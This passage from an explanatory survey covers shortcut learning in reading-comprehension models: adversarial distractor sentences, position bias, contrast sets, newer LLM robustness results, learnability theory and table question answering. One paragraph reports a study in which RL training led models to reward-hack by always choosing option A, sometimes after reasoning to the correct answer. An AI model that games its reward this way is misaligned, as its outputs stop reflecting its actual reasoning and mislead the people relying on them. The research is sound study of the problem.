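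4. Five crowd workers each correct the statement's grammar. Three others discard versions that are still ungrammatical or that conflict with the correct answer.

The program then tries every remaining version on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A milder variant, ADDONESENT, adds one of the approved sentences at random and needs no access to the model.

Jia and Liang call the resulting score *adversarial accuracy*. Ordinary accuracy is the average of v, the F1 of the model's answer, over all test examples. Adversarial accuracy is the same average after a procedure A has altered each example:

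Adv(f) = (1/N) Σ v(A(p, q, a, f), f)

Here f is the model, N is the number of examples, and p, q and a are the passage, question and correct answer. The score is meaningful only if the altered example is close to the original and people would still give the correct answer to it.

On 1,000 SQuAD questions, ADDSENT lowered the mean F1 of sixteen published models from 75.4 to 36.4. Jia and Liang developed the test using only four of the models, so they had not tuned it to the other twelve. When the added sentence was chosen at random, the mean was 46.6 and the best model scored 56.0.

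People did much better than the models. Their F1 fell from 92.6 to 89.2 with one added sentence chosen at random. It fell to 79.5 with the full ADDSENT procedure, but this figure exaggerates the effect because ADDSENT takes the worst result from up to five versions of each example, which gives people more chances to make an ordinary mistake. When people answered wrongly, they took their answer from the added sentence in 27.3% of cases, compared with 96.6% for the four models that Jia and Liang analysed closely.

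Jia and Liang read 100 added sentences that had misled one model, and only one could be taken as answering the question. In that sentence, the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". Some sentences were not even very plausible as answers. For example, after "Tanzania is curbing corruption" was added to the passage, the model answered "How does Kenya curb corruption?" with "corruption".

The questions that models still answered correctly also suggest word matching. ADDSENT always changes at least one word of the question, which may remove most of the false sentence's resemblance to a short question but little of its resemblance to a long one. For an ensemble of BiDAF models, questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of the successes and 11.8% of the failures. The ensemble also did better when the passage repeated part of the question exactly. The passage and question shared a four-word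 sequence in 41.5% of successes and 21.0% of failures. Presumably the true sentence then matched the question better than the false one did, so word matching led to the right answer.

Overlap with the question does not explain every failure. In another test, Jia and Liang searched for ten-word strings that would confuse a particular model, whether or not the strings made sense. Strings that could include words from the question reduced the mean F1 of four models from about 76 to 6.7. Strings drawn only from common English words still reduced it to 46.1. Ho and colleagues describe a similar, later attack in which short trigger texts made models give the same answer to 72% of SQuAD's "why" questions.

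Jia and Liang also retrained one model on sentences of the ADDSENT type, which protected it mainly against sentences made in the same way.

### Answers in an unexpected position

ADDSENT puts its sentence at the end of the passage, and the models readily answered from it. They had evidently not learned to answer only from the beginning, even though about a third of SQuAD's answers are in the first sentence. Ko and colleagues tested a much stronger skew by training models only on the questions whose answers are in the first sentence and comparing them with models trained on a random sample of the same size. The table gives F1 on SQuAD's development set.

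| Model | Random sample, all questions | First-sentence training, all questions | First-sentence training, answer in first sentence | First-sentence training, answer elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 70.5 | 27.9 | 72.9 | 4.3 |
| BERT | 85.1 | 37.5 | 85.8 | 12.1 |
| XLNet | 88.3 | 45.3 | 87.2 | 16.8 |

The random sample rules out a shortage of training data as the cause. Shuffling the sentences of the biased training passages brought BERT back to 81.9. Cutting off everything after the first sentence brought it back to 81.2, even though every answer was still in the first sentence, because favoring that sentence does not help a model find the answer when the passage has no others.

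The effect was weaker for later positions. BERT scored 43.1 after training on second-sentence answers and 58.0 after training on fourth-sentence answers, although the fourth-sentence training set was half as large. The fourth sentence starts at a different point in each passage, so its position is harder to learn. On NewsQA, a dataset of questions about CNN articles, BERT scored 28.0 when all 17,000 training answers were in the first sentence and 56.2 when the same number were elsewhere.

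BERT did not show this weakness when trained on all of SQuAD. Its F1 was 88.7 when the answer was in the first sentence and 88.6 when it was not. The first-sentence artifact is real, but at its natural strength it did not produce a measurable position shortcut in BERT, and the model failed only when Ko's group exaggerated the artifact.

### Missing, wrong and reworded input

Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, fine-tuned a separate BERT model on each of five datasets: SQuAD 2.0, TriviaQA, Natural Questions, QuAC, and NewsQA. They then altered the test questions or passages in several ways. SQuAD 2.0 is the original SQuAD plus about 50,000 questions that cannot be answered from the passage. TriviaQA pairs trivia questions with Wikipedia articles, Natural Questions contains Google searches, and QuAC contains questions that one crowd worker asked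 another about an article.

Sen and Saffari shuffled the sentences of the passage, shortened the question, added a filler word ("Who *really* was the Norse leader") or negated the question ("Who *wasn't* the Norse leader"). The scores are F1. In the last column, they kept the original answer as the reference, so a lower score is better.

| Dataset | Unaltered | Shuffled passage | First half of question | First word | No question | Filler word | Negated question |
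|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 70.5 | 36.4 | 22.8 | 49.5 | 69.5 | 2.0 |
| TriviaQA | 58.7 | 38.7 | 45.8 | 31.8 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 42.0 |
| Natural Questions | 73.5 | 64.5 | 61.4 | 50.3 | 32.7 | 67.6 | 68.9 |
| QuAC | 33.3 | 32.4 | 25.2 | 22.4 | 20.2 | 31.2 | 16.1 |
| NewsQA | 60.1 | 48.2 | 43.6 | 26.3 | 13.4 | 54.8 | 52.3 |

Shuffling the sentences in a passage lowered scores most on TriviaQA and NewsQA, whose passages average over 700 words. On SQuAD, scores fell by only five points. A person could also answer many SQuAD questions from shuffled sentences, because one sentence often contains everything needed, so the small drop is partly due to the questions themselves.

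Testing on shortened questions is similar to a partial-input baseline, but Sen and Saffari did not retrain the models on them. Although the format was unfamiliar, the model still reached an F1 of 50.3 on Natural Questions when given only the first word of each question. A program that used only that word to choose an answer from the passage, returning the first person for "who", the first date for "when" and so on, scored 35.9. On SQuAD, the model scored higher with no question at all than with one word, mainly because it did better on unanswerable questions.

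The filler words lowered scores by two to six points. This is oversensitivity, since "really" does not change the question's meaning, but the drop is small compared with the one ADDSENT's sentences caused in earlier models.

When questions were negated, the Natural Questions model kept 94% of its original score, so it mostly returned the old answer to a question that now asked for something else. The models trained on TriviaQA and NewsQA did little better. The SQuAD model almost never repeated the old answer, but it may have done this without understanding negation. In the SQuAD training data, 85% of the questions containing "n't" and 89% of those containing "never" were unanswerable. Crowd workers had apparently used negation as an easy way to write unanswerable questions, so a model could learn to give no answer whenever it saw these words. Sen and Saffari did not report testing the model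 separately on answerable questions with "never", which would help to show whether it understood negation.

Sen and Saffari also replaced the correct answers to some answerable training questions with random strings from the passage. With half of these answers wrong, the SQuAD model's F1 on answerable questions fell only from 78.5 to 73.9, and with 90% wrong it was still 32.1. The TriviaQA model's F1 fell from 46.8 to 10.9 with half wrong and to zero with 90% wrong. Sen and Saffari infer that some SQuAD questions are trivial to answer. That may be true, but this test is weaker evidence for it than their others. Even at 90% noise, SQuAD still had roughly 8,000 correctly answered training questions, and the random answers had no common pattern for the model to fit instead.

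They also ran all five models on all five test sets. More models answered an answerable question correctly when it shared many words with its passage, but high overlap also led more models to give answers to unanswerable questions. This agrees with Jia and Liang's findings, although BERT is a much stronger model than those they tested.

### Contrast sets

Automatic edits take little effort, but a program that could reliably change a question's answer would often need to answer the question first. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) therefore had researchers who knew the dataset well, and in most cases had created it, make the edits by hand. A *contrast set* is a small group of test examples made by editing one original, usually so that the correct answer changes. The researchers did not select edits by checking which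 ones a model got wrong, because that would have aimed the test at one model's weaknesses.

A Quoref passage about a secret agent, Matt Helm, includes the sentence "His assignment is to stop the sinister Tung-Tze, armed with spy gadgets." The question is who is armed with the gadgets, and the answer is Helm. Changing the end of the sentence to "even though he is armed with spy gadgets" makes the answer Tung-Tze. Almost all the words are the same in both versions, so any word that could serve as a clue to the first answer is still there in the second.

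Gardner's group report the average score on the edited examples and a stricter measure called *consistency*, the share of sets in which the model gets the original and every edited version right. Five of their ten datasets test reading comprehension. ROPES requires readers to apply a described cause and effect to a new situation, BoolQ has yes-or-no questions, and MC-TACO covers common sense about time. The scores are F1 for DROP and Quoref, accuracy for BoolQ, and exact match for ROPES and MC-TACO.

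| Dataset | Model | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | MTMSN | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | XLNet | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | RoBERTa | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | RoBERTa | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | RoBERTa | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

Part of the drop could come from harder questions. Researchers who had not written the edits answered a sample, and their scores fell from 95.2 to 88.4 on Quoref and from 76.0 to 73.0 on ROPES. The edits made Quoref somewhat harder, but the models lost about 15 points on each dataset. There was no human test for DROP, where the models' scores fell most.

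On DROP, comparing the types of edit gives some evidence that added difficulty isn't the main reason scores fall on altered questions. Crowd workers had usually asked about events in the order the passage gave them, so a model could learn to rely on that order. The researchers reversed the order in some questions and passages, or swapped the dates. They added a reasoning step to other questions, which should make them harder for anyone. MTMSN, a version of BERT adapted to DROP, scored 67.5 on the questions with an extra step and only 47.3 on those with reordered events. If added difficulty were the main cause, the opposite result would be more likely.

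A low score on contrast sets reveals cases that the model gets wrong. A high score is less informative because experts can write only a few of the possible edits to any passage, and the model may fail on the others.

### Results for newer models

The models in these experiments date from 2020 or earlier. Meta later ran Jia and Liang's test on its Llama 3 models, the largest of which has 405 billion parameters. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the models scored substantially lower on adversarial question answering than on ordinary SQuAD. There seems to be no published ADDSENT score for a model from 2025 or 2026, but there are results from similar tests.

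Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added irrelevant or misleading text to eleven benchmarks, including MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. They added either a random document or a text that a language model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The table gives scores on MuSiQue in percent.

| Model | Nothing added | Random document | Misleading text |
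|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0 | 73.7 | 45.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 75.0 | 64.0 | 22.2 |

The random document hardly affected Gemini 2.5 Pro, so extra length was not the problem. The misleading text cut its score by more than half, a larger proportional loss than ADDSENT caused on average in 2017. DeepSeek's model lost almost as much from a random document as from a misleading one. The results also depend heavily on the benchmark. On SealQA, which also supplies documents, misleading text lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score only from 65.6 to 64.0. Lee's group filtered out texts that would help a model, whereas Jia and Liang checked that their texts did not mislead people, so some of the texts Lee's group added may confuse people too. *Sieve and Sage* (2026)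 reports a smaller loss of about 30% on medical exam questions, from 35.1% to 24.6%, when an adversarial passage was added.

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) tested OpenAI's o3-mini and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on the DROP contrast sets. On the original questions, o3-mini had an F1 of 84.3, but it got every version right in only 53.5% of the sets. Llama had an F1 of 70.9 and got every version right in 35.5% of the sets, slightly below MTMSN's 39.0% five years earlier. The comparison is rough because MTMSN had been fine-tuned on DROP, while the newer models were given only three worked examples in the prompt.

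Gill's group also used CondaQA, a dataset about negation that pairs each question with four versions of a passage. People answered correctly for all four versions 81.6% of the time, compared with 45.9% for o3-mini and 48.5% for Llama 3.3. People answered 91.9% of the original questions correctly, so some drop is normal when all four answers must be right, but the models' scores dropped far more.

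Edits that leave the answer unchanged have had milder effects. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) replaced SQuAD passages with later versions from Wikipedia's edit history, as long as the answer still appeared in the text. The F1 scores of sixteen fine-tuned BERT-type models fell by at most 1% relative to their scores on the original SQuAD. Wu and colleagues then collected 234 questions by searching for edits that had caused these models to fail. On this set, the share of GPT-4o's replies containing a correct answer fell from 93.2% to 85.9%.

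Those questions are difficult by design, so the decline is weak evidence of how often an ordinary Wikipedia edit would mislead GPT-4o. Some of the edited passages may also be faulty. In a similar sample, annotators judged that people could still find the correct answer in 86% of the passages. On DROP, thirteen smaller language models lost an average of 22% of their score, but many DROP answers have to be calculated, and the numbers needed for the calculation may have changed even if the answer still appears in the edited passage.

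## Why does fine-tuning settle on a shortcut?

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's internal numbers, its *weights*, in small steps that reduce its *loss* on the training questions. The loss on one question, measured in nats, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer.

As an illustration, suppose that every passage has five sentences, that the model must pick the sentence containing the answer, and that for 90% of questions it is the first. A model that guesses evenly gives each sentence a probability of 0.2, and its loss is ln 5 = 1.61 nats per question. Now suppose the model learns only to give the first sentence 0.9 and each of the others 0.025. Its average loss becomes

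−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.025 = 0.46 nats

This crude rule uses neither the question nor the meaning of the passage, yet it removes about 71% of the loss. Once the model has learned it, the updates to the first sentence's score cancel out. Each question with its answer in the first sentence raises that score slightly, and each of the others lowers it by nine times as much, but the first-sentence questions are nine times as common. To improve further, the model has to learn to use the question and the meaning of the passage, which is much harder, and most of the training signal for that comes from the one question in ten whose answer is elsewhere.

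### Models learn the easy questions first

Ordinary datasets don't mark which questions a shortcut can answer, which makes it hard to check whether real models behave this way. For *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (2021), Lai, Zhang and colleagues therefore built two datasets from SQuAD, giving every question a shortcut version and a challenging version that requires the model to recognise a paraphrase.

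In the first dataset, QWM-Para, the shortcut is to match the question word. One passage says that Forbes rated Beyoncé the most powerful female musician and that she released an album with Lisa. To reword the question, the researchers machine-translated it into German, then Chinese, then back into English, which produced "Who was named the most influential music girl?" The challenging version keeps both names in the passage, while the shortcut version drops the sentence about Lisa, leaving Beyoncé as the only possible answer to "who".

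In the other dataset, SpM-Para, the shortcut is to find the sentence that repeats the question's words. The researchers reworded the answer sentence, so that the challenging passage contains only the reworded sentence, while the shortcut passage also contains the original. A hand check of 80 questions from the two datasets found 76 answerable. Answering required recognizing a paraphrase in 30 of the 36 answerable challenging versions, and the shortcut worked for 36 of the 40 shortcut versions.

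Lai's group then varied the share of shortcut versions in the training data from 0% to 90%. BiDAF's F1 on the challenging questions of QWM-Para fell from 69 to 55, while its score on the shortcut questions hardly changed. BERT did better overall but also declined, and both models showed the same trend on SpM-Para. Part of the drop may reflect having fewer challenging questions to train on. QWM-Para has 6,306 training entries, so a training set of that size with 90% shortcut versions has only about 630 challenging ones.

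The group trained BERT on one kind of question at a time to measure how hard each kind is to learn. On QWM-Para, BERT reached an F1 of 90% on its training questions after 250 steps with shortcut versions and 350 with challenging ones. The group also blocked some of the 768 units in BERT's last layer to imitate a smaller model. BERT needed 96 working units to reach 91% on the shortcut versions and 384 on the challenging ones.

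When the training data mixed shortcut and challenging questions, scores on the shortcut questions rose much faster at first. With 10% shortcut questions, the gap between BiDAF's two scores on QWM-Para peaked at 27 points, then narrowed to 24 as its score on challenging questions passed 60. With 90%, its score on shortcut questions stayed near 85 while its score on challenging questions barely moved for the next 800 steps. Most other combinations of model and dataset behaved similarly. The exceptions were BERT on QWM-Para, where the gap narrowed slightly even with 90% shortcut questions, and BERT on SpM-Para, where it did not narrow with 10%.

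Higher accuracy on passages with one candidate answer doesn't prove that a model relies on a shortcut, because those passages are easier for any reader. The timing of the model's improvement during training is more informative. Lai and colleagues suggest that after a model has learned the shortcut, it gets too few questions wrong to provide the training signal it needs to learn to recognize paraphrases. Their training curves are consistent with this explanation, but they did not test it separately.

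*Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models* (Du, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2021) describes the same order of learning in language inference and fact checking. The model first learns words strongly tied to one label, which accounts for the rapid early fall in the loss, and learns rarer, more informative words later. In 66% of MultiNLI examples, at least one of the three words estimated to contribute most to BERT's prediction was among the 5% most strongly tied to a label. The figure was 31% on the fact-checking dataset FEVER.

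### Which shortcut wins when several work

Real questions often allow several shortcuts at once. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, compared five of them, using fixed rules to sort questions into shortcut and anti-shortcut examples. Three apply to extractive questions:

- Position: take the answer from the first sentence.
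- Word matching: take it from the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question.
- Type matching: take the only name, date or other entity in the passage that fits the question word.

The other two apply to multiple-choice questions. With *word-label correlation*, the model picks the option containing the word most strongly associated with correct options in the training set. This word is "and" in RACE and "a" in ReClor, a dataset of logical-reasoning questions. With *lexical overlap*, the model picks the option with the largest share of words from the passage and question.

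Shinoda and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa only on questions that every shortcut answers correctly, so nothing in the training data favored one shortcut over another. They then tested the models on questions that only one shortcut answers and on questions that none do. On both SQuAD and Natural Questions, both models scored highest on questions that only the position shortcut answers, and this lead lasted throughout training. The models also scored higher on questions that only word matching or only type matching answers than on questions that no shortcut answers, so they had learned a mixture of shortcuts.

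On multiple-choice questions, models relied more on lexical overlap early in training but ended up relying more on word-label correlation. Shinoda's group suggest that BERT-type models can compare words across a text from the start, but need hundreds of training steps to learn that options containing "and" tend to be correct in RACE.

The group looked for an explanation in the *loss landscape*, which is the loss as a function of the model's weights. For each shortcut, they trained a model to use it, moved the model's weights in two random directions and plotted the loss on questions that could be answered with any of the shortcuts. The preferred shortcuts lay in wider, deeper basins. Training should find a wide basin more easily, because many combinations of weights lead into it. This evidence is only suggestive, because the plots show two directions out of millions and the group compared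 them by eye.

### Description length as a measure of learnability

A more exact measure is *description length*, the number of bits needed to transmit the correct answers to someone who already has the questions and passages. The sender encodes a small first block of answers at the cost of pure guessing. Sender and receiver then train identical models on that block and use the predictions to encode the next one, where an answer with predicted probability p costs −log₂ p bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat this until the last block. The total is

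L = Σᵢ Σₙ −log₂ p(yₙ | xₙ, θᵢ)

The inner sum covers the questions xₙ and answers yₙ in block i + 1, and θᵢ is the model's weights after training on the first i blocks. If a model learns the task from a few examples, most of the later answers take few bits to encode and the total is small. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, had used this method to study what information a model's internal representations contain. It improves on plain accuracy because it also reflects the effort needed to reach that accuracy.

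Shinoda's group calculated description lengths for sets of questions on which only one of the shortcuts works. The table gives the lengths in kilobits (thousands of bits). They are comparable only within a dataset, because the sets differ in size between datasets.

| Dataset | Questions | Working shortcut | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 1,400 | Position | 4.65 | 4.22 |
| SQuAD | 1,400 | Word matching | 4.94 | 3.73 |
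| SQuAD | 1,400 | Type matching | 5.75 | 4.52 |
| Natural Questions | 4,000 | Position | 6.28 | 5.37 |
| Natural Questions | 4,000 | Word matching | 12.24 | 9.08 |
| Natural Questions | 4,000 | Type matching | 11.76 | 8.83 |
| RACE | 3,000 | Word-label correlation | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| RACE | 3,000 | Lexical overlap | 4.16 | 3.55 |
| ReClor | 300 | Word-label correlation | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| ReClor | 300 | Lexical overlap | 0.55 | 0.52 |

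Encoding the answers by guessing among four options takes two bits per question, or 6 kilobits for the RACE set. BERT needed less than a tenth of that when the word "and" gave away the answer, so it must have learned the rule from very few examples. For the 300 ReClor questions, guessing takes 0.6 kilobits, and BERT needed almost as much when it could use lexical overlap.

In the training experiment, models usually preferred the shortcut with the shorter description. The exception is RoBERTa on SQuAD, where word matching has the shorter description (3.73 kilobits, against 4.22 for position), but RoBERTa still preferred position when both shortcuts worked. Shinoda and colleagues think that RoBERTa may be better than BERT at learning word matching. BERT's margin on SQuAD is also small, at 4.65 against 4.94 kilobits, with standard deviations of 0.12 and 0.24 over five runs. Description length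 predicts the preferred shortcut well when the difference is large, as on Natural Questions and RACE, but poorly when it is small.

### Predictivity and availability

In Shinoda's training sets, every shortcut always gave the correct answer. In ordinary data, an easy cue may be less reliable than a hard one, so a model has to trade off reliability against ease. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls these properties *predictivity*, how reliably a cue indicates the correct label, and *availability*, how easily a model can extract the cue from the input.

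Hermann's group generated artificial data with two cues. The core cue matched the label 90% of the time, and the shortcut cue matched it no more often than that. They then made the shortcut more available by multiplying its signal before mixing both cues into the input. Because the cues were correlated, even an ideal statistical classifier would make some use of the shortcut. They therefore measured *shortcut bias* as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the ideal classifier's.

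When the cues were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. If the shortcut's signal was strong enough, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. For instance, they were biased toward a shortcut that was right 85% of the time when its signal was 64 times as strong as the core cue's. Deeper networks were more biased, and purely linear ones had little bias.

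The paper also derives a condition for a very wide network with one hidden layer and a common nonlinear function, the ReLU. Such a network is more sensitive to cue 1 than to cue 2 when

a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂

Here a is the strength of a cue's signal, and μ increases with the cue's predictivity. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to a μ of 1.28, and 85% to 1.04. By this formula, the network becomes more sensitive to the less predictive cue once that cue's signal is about 1.24 times as strong as the other's. In a linear network, sensitivity does not depend on signal strength. The proof for the ReLU network uses several approximations, and the experiments used artificial data and images, so applying the result to question answering is an analogy.

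The analogy fits the SQuAD results. The first sentence is an easy cue to find but a weak predictor of the answer, and BERT relied on it only when Ko and colleagues made it perfectly predictive. Word overlap with the question is harder to compute but much more predictive, and the ADDSENT results suggest that models relied on it.

### What pretraining changes

How available a cue is to BERT depends on what it learned before fine-tuning. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) starts from a puzzle in language inference. A fine-tuned BERT model predicts that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences contain the same words. Yet a simple classifier can recover who did what from BERT's internal representations with more than 90% accuracy, so the fine-tuned model is not using information that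 BERT already has.

They hypothesize that two quantities determine which feature a model uses. The first is how extractable the correct feature is compared with the shortcut, which they measure by the ratio of the two features' description lengths. The second is the share of training examples that count as evidence against the shortcut because they contain it without the correct feature.

The first test used sequences of ten numbers, with the presence of the number 2 as the shortcut. When the correct rule was to look for the number 1, which is about equally easy, a small network made no errors once 0.1% of its training examples were counterexamples to the shortcut. When the rule was that the first and last numbers match, its description length was 398 kilobits, compared with 0.37 kilobits for the shortcut, and the network kept making errors even when counterexamples made up a large part of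 the training data.

Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned language models to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, using 20 sets of generated sentences. The more extractable the correct feature was relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples a model needed for nearly perfect performance. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. When the correct feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, models used it without seeing any counterexamples. Lovering and colleagues conclude that if pretraining has not made a feature accessible enough, fine-tuning may fail to uncover it. They did not manipulate extractability directly, so they have not shown that it causes models to prefer one feature over another. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports a similar preference in models trained with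 rewards instead of labelled answers.

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained RoBERTa models on between one million and one billion words and compared them with the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. They then fine-tuned each model on labelled sentences that fitted two rules equally well, one grammatical and one superficial. For example, the sentences labelled 1 might all have a main verb ending in "-ing" and contain the word "the", while those labelled 0 have neither feature. They tested which rule each model had learned on new sentences for which the two rules gave different labels.

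Most of the models could learn the grammatical rules when nothing else predicted the label, even after little pretraining. But when a grammatical rule and a superficial one both fit the training data, all the models with up to a billion words of pretraining mostly followed the superficial rule. Only the public RoBERTa often chose the grammatical rule, though it frequently did not. Models with more pretraining also needed fewer counterexamples to switch to the grammatical rules. The billion-word model switched when counterexamples made up between 0.1% and 0.3% of its training data, and the models with 10 and 100 million words switched between 0.3% and 1%, while the smallest model never fully switched.

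This may explain why RoBERTa did better than BERT on the questions in Shinoda's experiment that no shortcut could answer. The two models have the same architecture, so the difference comes from their weights at the start of fine-tuning. However, pretraining left some superficial preferences in place. The RoBERTa models rarely relied on sentence length but strongly favored a rule about capital letters.

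### How many counterexamples are enough?

Shinoda and colleagues found much higher rates for question answering than the 1% or less in these grammar experiments. They trained BERT on 5,000 SQuAD questions or 4,000 RACE questions and varied the share of anti-shortcut examples from zero to 100%. The model scored equally well on shortcut and anti-shortcut examples when the anti-shortcut share was 70% for position, 80% for word-label correlation and 90% for lexical overlap. For word matching and type matching, it did better on shortcut examples at almost every share.

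The figure for position is consistent with the finding that BERT shows no position preference after training on all of SQuAD, where about 68% of answers lie outside the first sentence.

Shinoda's group conclude that shortcuts that are easier to learn need fewer anti-shortcut examples, whereas Lovering's group found that a shortcut that was easy relative to the correct feature needed more. The difference may come from what they measured. Lovering's group looked for the point at which a model made almost no errors on generated sentences with a known correct rule. Shinoda's group looked for the point at which a model scored equally on two sets of natural questions, which may differ in difficulty. An answer in the third sentence is no harder to understand than one in the first, but when the answer is not in the sentence most like the question, a reader usually has to recognise a paraphrase or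 reject a tempting alternative. A gap in scores could then remain even if the model used no shortcut, so the 70%, 80% and 90% figures are weak evidence about how much rebalancing is needed to repair a dataset.

The total amount of data may matter as well as the mix. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the rule p with the smallest total cost

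L(p) + N · D(p)

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits needed per example because the rule predicts imperfectly. A shortcut has a small L(p) but a larger D(p), so it needs fewer bits in total than a more accurate, more complex rule only when there are few training examples. In the five-sentence illustration, the position rule leaves a loss of 0.46 nats, or 0.67 bits, per question. If a rule that reads the passage made no mistakes but took 20,000 more bits to describe, its total would be lower after about 30,000 questions.

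Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, in which color was an easy but unreliable cue to the label. As the dataset grew, the networks switched cues in the order the theory predicts. But more data does not always help. If every answer were in the first sentence, a model would gain nothing by learning to read, however large the dataset. A very large dataset can also make it worthwhile to learn complicated cues that exist only in that dataset.

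There is also evidence that a small minority of anti-shortcut examples can be enough to keep a model from settling on the shortcut. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind BERT, to tell whether the sum of five numbers was odd or even. The shortcut was to check only the largest number. Two-layer models learned the true rule in 23 of 30 runs when 90% of the examples were shortcut examples, but in none of 30 when the share was 50%. One-layer models with a single attention head did the opposite, learning the rule in 10 of 30 runs at 50% and in none at 90%.

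Chou and Hoang argue that once the shortcut answers the majority of examples with almost no loss, those examples stop changing the weights. The minority then dominates training. When the majority made up 90% of the examples, the minority's effect on the weights was 9 to 17 times as large. A model with enough capacity can reorganise in response, while a smaller one keeps relying on the shortcut.

The result is an exception to the simple account, but it may not carry over to ordinary fine-tuning. The models went through the data 15,000 times, whereas Warstadt's group fine-tuned for five passes. At a share of 50%, the shortcut predicts nothing in this task, so the failures there show how hard the true rule is to learn without help, not that balanced data encourages shortcuts. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 runs reached the true rule at 90%, but 15 of them later lost it.

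When the training data contains no anti-shortcut examples, even much larger models can adopt a shortcut. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct outputs, on four-option school mathematics problems where the correct option was always A. On test problems with shuffled options, the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82% to 31%, and the share of its answers that were A rose from 26% to 94%. The larger models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family kept high accuracy after the same training.

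Models that adopted the shortcut could sometimes still work out the answer. Qwen2.5-3B often reached the right number and then chose A. A language model judge found correct reasoning followed by a wrong choice in 66% of Qwen2.5-3B's test answers, compared with 6% after training on shuffled options. An automatic check of the last number in the reasoning gave a much lower rate, 19%, but that was also up from zero. After 200 more training steps with shuffled options, the rate found by the judge dropped to about 1% for this model, but only from 43% to 25% for the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B.

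## What shortcuts do table question-answering datasets teach?

In a table, row positions and column names can give away answers, much as sentence positions and repeated words do in a passage. Language models process text as a single sequence, so a developer first has to convert the table into a sequence of text. The format of that text determines which of these cues the model receives.

### How a model reads a table

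The usual method is to write the table out row by row after the question. The documentation page Hugging Face's *TAPEX* has an example with three actors and the number of movies each has made. In the format it describes, the input is:

how many movies does leonardo di caprio have? col: actors | number of movies row 1 : brad pitt | 87 row 2 : leonardo di caprio | 53 row 3 : george clooney | 69

The model outputs "53". The text includes row numbers, which indicate to the model that Brad Pitt comes first. The question is also an anti-shortcut example for the counting rule, which would give 1.

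In *TAPEX*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained BART, a model that reads one text and generates another, on up to five million queries in the database language SQL and their results. For example, a query for the earliest French city in a table of Olympic Games returns "Paris". After fine-tuning on ordinary questions, the model writes its answer word by word, so it can produce a number that is not in the table. TAPEX scored 57.5% on WikiTableQuestions, compared with 38.0% for BART fine-tuned without the SQL training.

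*OmniTab* (Jiang, Mao and colleagues, 2022) builds on TAPEX with two more kinds of training data. The first is Wikipedia sentences about a table, with the words that match its cells hidden, so the model has to use the table to fill in "Spider-Man" or "$114.8 million". The second is English questions that a language model produced from SQL queries. OmniTab beat the previous best score on WikiTableQuestions by 2.7 points.

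TAPAS works differently. Herzig, Nowak and colleagues (2020), in *TAPAS*, adapted BERT to choose cells and an operation instead of writing an answer. Each word from the table carries codes for its row, its column and, if the cell holds a number or date, its rank within the column. The model then works in three steps:

1. It chooses a column and gives each cell in it a probability of being relevant.
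2. It chooses an operation: count, sum, average or none.
3. It keeps the cells with a probability above 0.5 and applies the operation to them.

For "Average time as champion for top 2 wrestlers?", the correct cells contain 3,749 and 3,103 days, and their average is 3,426.

The training data gives only the final answer, so nobody tells the model which cells or operation to use. When the answer is a number that does not appear in the table, TAPAS computes an expected result

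s = Σ p(o) · r(o)

where p(o) is the probability it gives to operation o, and r(o) is the result of that operation with each cell weighted by its own probability. For a count, r is the sum of the cell probabilities. For a sum, it is the sum of each probability times the cell's value, and for an average it is the second figure divided by the first. Training changes the probabilities to bring s closer to the correct answer.

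A model can reach a correct answer the wrong way. If the answer is 5, counting any five cells will produce it. Herzig's group checked for this by hand in a sample of 200 predictions on WikiTableQuestions, and in 96% of the correct answers that used an operation, TAPAS had also selected the right cells. But TAPAS cannot subtract one cell from another, so whatever it learns from the data, it cannot answer the Olympics question about how many more participants there were in 1900 than in the first year.

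### Artifacts in table questions

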